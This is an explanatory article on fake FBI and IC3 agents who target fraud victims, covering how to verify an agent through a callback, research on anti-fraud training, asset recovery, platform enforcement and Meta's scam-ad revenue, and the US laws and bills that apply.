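When someone claims to be from the FBI, the FBI advises people to confirm it with their local field office. Suppose a man in Baltimore has lost $18,000 to a fake investment platform. He gets a Facebook message from "Special Agent Mark Ellis" of the Baltimore office, who knows the amount and quotes a case number. The man can check it in four steps:

1. He stops replying, leaves any links alone and takes screenshots of the profile and messages in case they disappear.
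2. He types `fbi.gov` into his browser and finds the Baltimore office's phone number there. If he has already opened a link from "Ellis", he uses another device, because the link may have installed malicious software.
3. He calls the office and asks whether Mark Ellis works there, and whether Ellis has been trying to reach him.
4. If the answer to both questions is yes, he asks the office to connect him and continues through that number. If it is no, he reports the profile to Facebook and to IC3.

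The second question in step 3 is essential because scammers use the names of real employees. The office could confirm that it has an agent called Ellis even if someone else is writing the messages. For the same reason, the man shouldn't go back to the Messenger chat once he has confirmed the name.

The person who answers the callback may need time to confirm that the agent is real, particularly if the agent works in another city, but a real investigation can wait a day. The FBI says that scammers often keep victims on the phone during the fraud or urge them not to tell family, banks or the police, so an "agent" objecting to a callback is another reason to make one.

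### Badges, caller ID and case numbers

A fake agent may offer several kinds of evidence that look official. None of them can replace the call:

| Evidence | Why it does not prove identity |
|---|---|
| Badge or ID card | Scammers send photographs of fake ones, and few people know what a real one looks like |
| An FBI number on caller ID | Scammers can make a phone display a number that belongs to someone else |
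| An email from a .gov address | Scammers can forge the sender's address |
| A video call | Software can swap the caller's face, and some scammers wear fake uniforms in mock government offices |
| A case number | A scammer can invent one, or get a real one by filing a report |
| Details of the loss | The original scammers know them, as may anyone who bought their list or read the victim's posts |

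An email address can expose a fake. Genuine FBI emails come from addresses ending in .gov, according to WMAR-2 News, so a message from an "agent" with a Gmail account is not genuine. In 2022 the FBI told people to ask for credentials "to validate identity", but in September 2026 it told them to also check those credentials with the agency.

Criminals in Australia have even used a real police reporting system to support their story. The Australian Federal Police's 2025 warning, *Scammers impersonate police to target victims for cryptocurrency/seed wallet theft*, describes how they misused ReportCyber, the national service for reporting cybercrime. The scammers first obtained a person's email address and phone number, then filed a false report in that person's name. Because ReportCyber lets people file reports on behalf of victims, the scammers received a genuine reference number.

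In the case the police describe, someone claiming to be a federal officer phoned the target and said that police had made an arrest over the weekend and found the target's details in a data breach. The caller gave the reference number and suggested looking it up on ReportCyber's website. The target entered an email address and the report appeared. A second caller, supposedly from a cryptocurrency company, quoted the same number and asked the target to move money to a "cold storage" account, which would have belonged to the scammers. The target became suspicious and hung up.

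Scamwatch, an Australian government site about scams, adds that some callers ask for the one-time PIN that ReportCyber emails to the target, or for the secret phrase that opens a cryptocurrency wallet. Neither body gives the number of victims.

The target found a real report on the right website, but that showed only that somebody had filed one, not who was on the phone. The second caller's use of the same number didn't confirm either caller's identity, since the two were working together. Calling the police on a number from their own website would have tested whether the callers were who they claimed to be.

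The same trick would be harder with IC3. A scammer could file a false complaint in someone else's name, but IC3 sends no copies or updates, so the scammer would have nothing official to show the victim.

### Do warnings and training work?

This advice helps only if people remember it when a scammer writes to them, perhaps weeks after reading it. Scheibe and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on past fraud victims, the group that recovery scammers target. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, they found participants through the US Postal Inspection Service and a commercial company and did not ask for their consent in advance. Trained volunteers from an AARP call centre phoned participants to warn them about fraud, and a few weeks later a caller tried a mock scam on them.

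Some participants had heard a warning about that particular scam and others about a different one. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, which reviews the experiment, reports that both warnings made people less susceptible. The specific warning led more people to refuse outright instead of just expressing doubt, but its effect seemed to wear off, while the other warning's did not. An alert about fake IC3 agents might therefore work well for a short time, but a more general habit, such as calling an organisation back, may last longer.

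Reminders can also help. For *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (2022), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues invited 2,600 members of an American survey panel to an online experiment. Some saw a short video about investment fraud, some read a short text and the rest got nothing. Participants then considered three investments, two of which showed signs of fraud. The lessons made people less susceptible, but the effect was still present after three months only if they had received a reminder. After six months, people who had received the reminder were nine percentage points more likely than the control group to answer all five questions correctly in a quiz on the material, according to the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center. The quiz didn't test whether they would turn down a scammer.

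IC3 gives complainants one well-timed warning by requiring them to accept that it will not contact them. It can't easily email a reminder later, because complainants would then have to learn to tell real IC3 emails from fake ones.

Training can also make people distrust genuine messages. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults judged a mix of real and fraudulent emails before and after training. They got no better at telling the two apart, but those who had read the material or worked through an interactive version became more inclined to call any email a scam. For example, someone who receives five scams and five genuine emails might reject three scams and one genuine email before the training, and four scams and two genuine emails afterwards. They avoid one more scam but also reject one more message they needed, such as the one Karen received from the FBI.

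The distrust may be temporary. Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, ran a randomised trial of their own mobile game with 3,000 people in India. The game takes players through simulated scams, including some by people posing as officials, and then explains the manipulation. One group played it for about 15 minutes, another watched awareness videos and read safety tips for about ten minutes, and a third played an unrelated game. Everyone then judged ten scenarios, five of which were scams.

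Compared with the unrelated game, the scam game made people better at recognising scams, an improvement the researchers call moderate. The videos helped less. Both also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback and discounts. After 21 days that suspicion had faded, but people who had played the scam game were still better at recognising scams than before they played. The researchers recontacted only the two trained groups, so practice with the test could explain part of the lasting gain. It is also unclear whether people who regain their trust in discount offers would trust an FBI agent who contacted them unexpectedly.

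A single warning during a scam may not be enough. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 60 people went through a simulated phone scam, some with one warning and some with none. The warned group was slightly more suspicious, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.339). A study of 60 people would usually fail to detect an effect that small, so the result doesn't show that such warnings are useless.

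Surveys suggest a larger benefit from knowing about fraud, but they are weaker evidence. *In their own words* reports that among people who had faced a fraud attempt in 2020, 15.3% of those who said they had used their knowledge of fraud became victims, compared with 35.6% of the others. The knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because people who see through a scam tend to credit what they knew, and those who miss it have less to report.

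*Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research* reports, based on interviews, that fear of scams made older people reluctant to take part in a study. Researchers left several voicemails, explained who they were and said when they would call, but this reassured people only a little. Both an FBI agent and a scammer could take these steps, so they don't show that a contact is genuine.

These experiments measured suspicion, recognition and willingness to go along with an offer, but not whether training makes people look up a number and call it. That result would be more useful here, because someone who calls doesn't need to be good at spotting fakes, and a real agent loses only some time.

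### What official recovery looks like

The FBI's main way of stopping stolen money is the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, IC3's process for freezing transfers. The victim starts it by contacting their bank and filing a complaint with the full details of the payment. IC3's Recovery Asset Team then works with the banks and, for transfers abroad, with the US Treasury's financial crime unit and police in other countries.

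In August 2025, for example, people buying a home sent more than $449,000 to criminals who had impersonated their lawyers by email. The buyers told their bank, and the lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank but could not reach it. After the buyers filed a complaint, the team contacted that bank, which confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

In 2025 the process froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases, according to the FBI. The bureau calls this a 58% success rate, based on the amount of money rather than the number of cases. That rate does not measure a typical victim's chances. The frozen money equaled about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 that year, and the average case involved almost $300,000. In the past, most cases concerned business email compromise, in which criminals trick someone into sending a payment to the wrong account, often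 by posing as a supplier or colleague.

Older victims of investment fraud rarely benefit from these freezes. Only 642 of the cases involved people aged 60 or over, and 64 of those were investment frauds. The team froze about half the money in the 642 cases. A freeze stops the money from moving, but the victim still has to get it back.

Cryptocurrency is harder to recover because no bank can reverse the payment. An FBI unit traces it and seeks court orders to seize it, but Ward quotes Barnacle as saying the amounts the unit freezes or seizes are "very, very small" compared with the losses. Only one of the 60 or so victims Merz had contacted had got any money back.

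A fake agent typically makes recovery sound far easier than it is. The best chance of freezing the money comes soon after the transfer, through the victim's own bank, but a fake agent may appear weeks later and claim to have already recovered it. A late message isn't necessarily false, because seizures can take much longer than freezes. But law enforcement doesn't charge victims for investigating, so a contact who asks for a fee isn't from the FBI.

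### After sending money or data to an impostor

Someone who has paid a fake agent should stop all contact and call their bank at once. The FBI advises asking for a recall of the transfer, together with any indemnification documents (a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if it returns the money wrongly). The other urgent steps depend on what the scammer received:

- For cryptocurrency sent from an exchange, the victim should contact the exchange immediately. The FBI says the most useful details to report are the cryptocurrency addresses, the amount and type of currency, the date and time, and the transaction ID.
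- If the scammer has a wallet's recovery phrase, changing a password won't help. The victim has to move whatever is left to a new wallet with a new phrase.
- For a gift card, the victim should call the company that issued it and keep the card and receipt.
- If the scammer has passwords, or the victim opened a link, the victim should change the passwords on a device that the scammer could not have reached.
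- If the scammer has a Social Security number, the victim can freeze their credit with the three main US credit bureaus, which makes it harder for anyone to open accounts in their name.

The victim should then file a complaint at `www.ic3.gov` and report the crime to the local police. The FBI tells people with an urgent matter to contact the police directly. People aged 60 or over can call the Department of Justice's Elder Justice Hotline at 833-372-8311 for help filing the complaint.

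Anyone who used a fake IC3 site has to report the original fraud as well, and anyone who has already filed a real complaint has to file a new one. IC3 doesn't accept attachments, so victims should keep the screenshots, receipts and chat transcripts themselves. It makes sense to save the chat before blocking the scammer or reporting the profile, since the platform may remove it.

A victim who has paid twice can expect more offers of help from scammers. Karen had recovered nothing when she spoke to WMAR-2 News, and neither had Michael, another victim in the report, who lost $50,000. Recovery scammers had already approached both of them.

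## What platforms, regulators and prosecutors can do

A victim who recognises a fake FBI agent can block the account, but only the platform can remove it, and only a prosecutor or regulator can punish the person behind it. In its July alert, the FBI tells people to report IC3 impostors to the platform's safety or support contacts. The *Quarterly Scam Report* from the Social Security Administration's inspector general gives the same advice about people who impersonate that agency.

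### The life of a fake account

Anyone can open a Facebook account with a name, a birth date and an email address or phone number. A scammer who wants a more convincing account can buy an existing one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The paper gives the median price as $157 in one passage and $120 in another. Selling accounts isn't illegal in itself, though it breaks the platforms' rules. About 30% of the accounts dated from before 2020, and a fake agent looks more genuine with an old profile than with a new one.

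*Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) describes three stages at which platforms can detect a fake account. At registration, they can check whether several accounts come from the same internet address. Soon afterwards, they can look for new accounts that send many friend requests, most of which are rejected. Later, they can analyse the account's posts and connections. AI tools now produce realistic profile pictures, biographies and posts, so these are less useful as evidence. Connections are harder to fake because real users have to accept them.

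The fake agent in the Messenger scheme probably escapes most of these checks. He needs to message only one person, whose name he may already know, and he doesn't need friends or posts. If he bought an old account, he also skipped registration.

A page that calls itself IC3 ought to be easier to catch than most impostors. IC3 has no social media accounts, so every page that claims to be IC3 is fake, and the platform doesn't have to decide which of two accounts is genuine.

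Meta, which owns Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, forbids impersonation and fraud, and Telegram's terms forbid using the service to scam people. On both companies' apps, users can report an account from its profile. Telegram sometimes labels an account "scam" or "fake" instead of removing it.

Reporting a scammer to a platform may achieve very little. The best evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in a late 2025 series, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. By 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, and hoped at the time to reduce that to no more than 75%. It may handle reports better now. Meta told Reuters that user reports of scams had fallen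 by 50% in a year, but that could be because there are fewer scams or because people have learned that reporting doesn't help.

In one case Reuters investigated, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote cryptocurrency. She and dozens of her friends reported the account repeatedly, and she estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. After about a month, a former army officer who trusted her told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues had lost money by the time Meta took the account offline.

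After a platform removes an account, the scammer can open or buy another. The scammer loses the old account's friends and messages but doesn't need them if the victim has already moved to Telegram.

### How long do impostors last?

No one seems to have published a count of fake FBI accounts or measured how long they stay up. The nearest substitute comes from Beluri and colleagues, who studied accounts offered for sale. Of these, 11,457 had a visible link to a profile, and the researchers later checked which of those profiles had become inactive.

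| Platform | Accounts checked | Inactive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,700 | 816 | 48.0% |
| Instagram | 2,023 | 939 | 46.4% |
| X | 814 | 152 | 18.7% |
| Facebook | 649 | 37 | 5.7% |
| YouTube | 6,271 | 315 | 5.0% |
| All | 11,457 | 2,259 | 19.7% |

The last column, which the researchers call "blocking efficacy", overstates how much the platforms blocked, because an account also counts as inactive if its owner deleted it or, on X, changed its name. On the other hand, some of the accounts may never have done anything that deserved removal. The researchers classed 512 of the 649 Facebook accounts as scam accounts, but their definition included posting motivational phrases to attract attention.

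Only 188 of the 3,769 scam accounts across the five platforms were impersonators. Of these, 135 posed as technical support and 53 as public figures. The study has no category for government officials.

*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) confirms that an account's disappearance is a poor measure of enforcement. It followed accounts on Twitter, now X, that people had checked with Botometer, a tool for identifying automated accounts. In August 2026 the researchers looked up 5,000 of these accounts, half of which had vanished from a sample of tweets after the first check. X had suspended 13.3% of those that had remained in the sample, compared with a slightly lower share of those that had vanished. The researchers suggest that enforcement may come long after people become suspicious. However, people also check real accounts, so X had no reason to suspend many of these, and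 a bot is not necessarily an impostor.

### What Meta earns from scam advertising

The fake IC3 page that Malwarebytes found carried an advertisement, and the FBI says some victims first saw an advertisement on social media or a forum. If the scammer paid for it, the platform that showed it earned money from the fraud.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to Reuters. The company also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. The $7 billion is closer to what Meta earns from fraud, because the $16 billion includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products.

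Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that the true figure was lower, but declined to provide that figure. He also said the documents gave a selective view, that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Suspects below that threshold can keep advertising, but Meta charges them more in the auctions that decide which advertisements people see. Stone said that the higher prices make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

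Impersonating an official did not necessarily break Meta's rules. In April 2025, its staff found $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one document says. Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons.

### Who could be charged or sued over a fake FBI page?

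Suppose a man in Florida runs a Facebook page called "FBI Fraud Recovery" and pays to advertise it. On Messenger he tells a woman in Ohio that he is a special agent, and he charges her $800 to release her stolen money. Several US laws apply to him:

| Law | What it forbids | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 912 | Pretending to be a federal officer or employee, and either acting as one or demanding or obtaining something of value | Up to three years in prison |
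| 18 U.S.C. 709 | Using the FBI's name or initials in an advertisement or other publication to suggest, without permission, that the bureau approves of it | Up to one year in prison |
| 18 U.S.C. 1343 (wire fraud) | Using interstate electronic communications to carry out a fraud | Usually up to 20 years in prison |
| FTC impersonation rule, in force since April 2024 | Falsely posing as a government body or officer, or claiming to be affiliated with one, in commerce | Civil penalties and refunds |

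The man breaks section 912 when he asks for the $800, even if the woman refuses to pay. His advertisement breaks section 709, and a US attorney can also ask a court to stop him from using the FBI's name. Wire fraud carries the longest sentence. Joshua Aaron Holmes, the fake federal agent convicted by a jury in Tennessee, received 14 years for conspiracy, far more than section 912 allows.

Section 709 applies less clearly to the page that Malwarebytes found, because that advertisement mentioned only IC3. The section protects the words "Federal Bureau of Investigation", the initials "F.B.I." and imitations of them. The FTC's rule covers the page more clearly, because it prohibits impersonating any government body or falsely claiming affiliation with one. Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so the woman in Ohio couldn't sue under it, but she could sue the man for fraud under state law if she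 could find him.

She would have more trouble suing Meta. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. A court would probably dismiss a claim that Meta should have taken the page down. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company knowingly took part in the fraud, and a slow response to reports wouldn't be enough.

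Section 230 also doesn't block every civil claim. In *Calise v. Meta*, a 2024 case about scam advertisements on Facebook, a federal appeals court let users pursue their claim that Meta had broken its contractual promises to deal with such ads, but held that Section 230 barred their other claims, including negligence. State and territorial governments can sue too. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands filed a lawsuit accusing Meta of profiting from scams, which the company denies.

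### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would apply to parts of the FBI's two schemes:

| Bill | Main proposal | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM Act (S. 3774, H.R. 7548) | Platforms must verify advertisers and act on scam advertisements | Introduced in February 2026; Senate version sent to the Commerce Committee |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982, H.R. 7786) | New crime of realistic digital impersonation with intent to defraud | Introduced in March 2026; Senate version sent to the Commerce Committee |
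| Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495) | Ban on using AI to copy someone's voice or image to defraud | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in December 2025 |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Heavier penalties for fraud that uses AI | Introduced in the House in November 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) | Platforms must remove deepfakes that the person shown has not licensed | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee on 18 June 2026 |

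None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the SCAM Act and the AI Fraud Accountability Act in August. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The NO FAKES Act is the only proposal with a reported committee vote. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes the bill's removal requirement, which could help the FBI leader in the fake video. The requirement would not address a copied complaint form or a text message from an invented agent.

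The AI Fraud Accountability Act would cover the impersonation of imaginary people as well as real ones, according to the Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026). A scammer could therefore break the law by using a deepfake of an agent who doesn't exist. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, the bill concerns realistic fake audio or video, so a scammer who poses as an agent only in text would fall outside it. Offenders could face up to three years in prison, the same maximum as under section 912. The bill would also apply to people outside the United States, but authorities would still have to arrest them.

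Longer prison sentences may not add much either. Under the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, fraudsters who used AI could face fines of $1 million to $2 million and maximum sentences of 20 to 30 years, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025). Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank, though the higher fines would be new in many cases.

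The National Strategy for Combating Scams Act would require the FBI to develop a national strategy against scams, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. In its March 2026 AI framework, the White House asks Congress to strengthen existing enforcement against AI-enabled impersonation, but not to create a new AI regulator.

### Should platforms have to verify advertisers?

The *SCAM Act* (2026) would make the largest change for platforms. Before accepting a paid advertisement, a platform would have to check the advertiser's legal name, location and government identification, or a company's registration documents. The platform would have 72 hours to investigate a reported advertisement and another 24 hours to remove it if it broke the law. The FTC, state attorneys general and injured users could all sue. A court could award users three times their losses if the platform had acted knowingly.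 Section 230's protection for publishers would not apply to violations.

The bill wouldn't affect much of what the FBI described. It covers advertisements for which a platform accepted payment, so it excludes private messages, free pages and unpaid videos. It defines a platform as a service that mainly hosts users' content, which probably excludes the search engines that sell sponsored links to copied websites. The FBI does not say whether anyone paid to promote the deepfake videos.

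Supporters of the bill argue that a company that profits from an advertisement should have to make sure it isn't a scam. *Congress targets scam ads on social platforms*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that the bill ties liability to the sale of the advertisement rather than to the speech in it. The platform is also the only party that deals with the advertiser before anyone loses money.

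Meta's documents strengthen this case because they show that the company expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. A company in that position can make more money by paying the fines. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, or 1.2% of its 2024 revenue, and that it could verify them in any country in under six weeks. It has required identification for political advertisements since 2018, and Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

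The strongest objection to verifying advertisers is that honest ones would bear the cost and delay while organised scammers got around the checks. A consultancy hired by Meta found that advertisers in China can rent established accounts and use AI to forge documents. A Reuters reporter rented access to such accounts for $30 or less each and ran an advertisement that promised returns of 10% a week and reached more than 20,000 users. Meta estimated that blocking unverified advertisers, some of whom run legitimate businesses, could cost it up to 4.8% of revenue. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures.

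A 2023 Taiwanese law required platforms to verify people who advertised financial products, and the government extended this to all advertisers the following year. Regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied.

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that scam advertisements involving investments fell by 96% and those involving impersonation by 94%. Meta's tests in the places that required verification found an immediate reduction of up to 29%. The ministry's figures cover a year of stricter regulation that also included an AI system to scan advertisements and a website where citizens could report them. The 29% is therefore a better estimate of the initial effect of verification alone.

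Meta also found that its system showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries, so the company kept much of the revenue. Americans may therefore be seeing advertisements that Taiwan has blocked, which seems a good reason for the United States to have the same rule, although opponents could say that one country's rule only moves the problem.

Badges are a weaker form of verification. Meta sells them to businesses for up to $349.99 a month, along with customer support and protection against impersonation. A badge can show that Meta checked who runs an account, but not that the person is an FBI agent. Telegram's check marks are mainly for official channels, groups and bots. IC3 has no account on either service, so it can't have a genuine badge.

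### Should they repay victims?

A stricter proposal would make platforms repay people who lose money to scams on them. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse most victims of fraudulent bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, but social media companies don't contribute. In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on a rule that would let banks recover such refunds from a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Meta calculated that liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion.

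The argument for making companies repay victims is that victims rarely get their money back any other way, and that a company will try harder to prevent losses it has to pay for. A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Banks can reasonably question why they should cover all of the repayments.

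However, a platform usually doesn't see the payment and can't easily check what a victim lost. If a conversation moved from Messenger to Telegram and ended with a gift card, several companies could blame each other, and it isn't obvious which one could have stopped the fraud. A platform that had to pay for every loss might also monitor private messages more closely or close accounts on weak evidence. The European rule avoids some of these problems because it applies only if the platform already knew about the content. It would have helped the Canadian recruiter's friends, since Meta had many reports about her account, but it wouldn't help the first victim of a new account.

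Taiwan's results are fairly strong evidence for verifying advertisers. The case for repayment is less certain because British banks' experience doesn't show how a social media company would respond.

### Arrests, seizures and their limits

The FBI's most direct results against fake officials have come from India. Its 2025 annual report attributes about 175 arrests that year to joint operations with Indian police against call centres. One call centre, the A.K. Group in Georgia, employed over 80 people, so 175 arrests could have closed a few centres or removed a few workers from many. The number doesn't show how much fraud the operations prevented.

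The Justice Department, the FBI and the Secret Service formed the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 to pursue the Southeast Asian groups behind cryptocurrency investment fraud. At its launch, officials said they had seized more than $400 million in cryptocurrency, compared with the more than $8 billion that people reported losing to investment scams in 2025. The strike force does not mainly target fake FBI agents, but by reducing investment fraud it might leave fewer victims for recovery scammers to target later.

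There seems to be no public record of an arrest, a criminal charge or a website seizure specifically for impersonating IC3. The July alert mentions none. Holmes's case is similar, but he was within reach of an American court.

Many scammers are abroad, beyond the reach of prosecutors. In March 2025, prosecutors in Illinois announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from a stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw in victims. They charged seven people from Taiwan and Malaysia, but when Reuters reported on the case that December, all seven were still believed to be at large abroad. After the Canadian recruiter's account was hacked, a police investigator in Edmonton helped trace C$65,000 of the victims' money to Nigeria, where he said the police had no power over the bank accounts.

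Investigators can sometimes seize a website without finding its owner. An American company runs the registry for .com and .net addresses, so a US court can order it to hand over a domain such as `practicinglawyer.net`, wherever the scammer lives. The scammer can put the same copied page up at a new address within hours and promote it from new accounts. A seizure still protects anyone who follows the old link, which matters most while a video is spreading.
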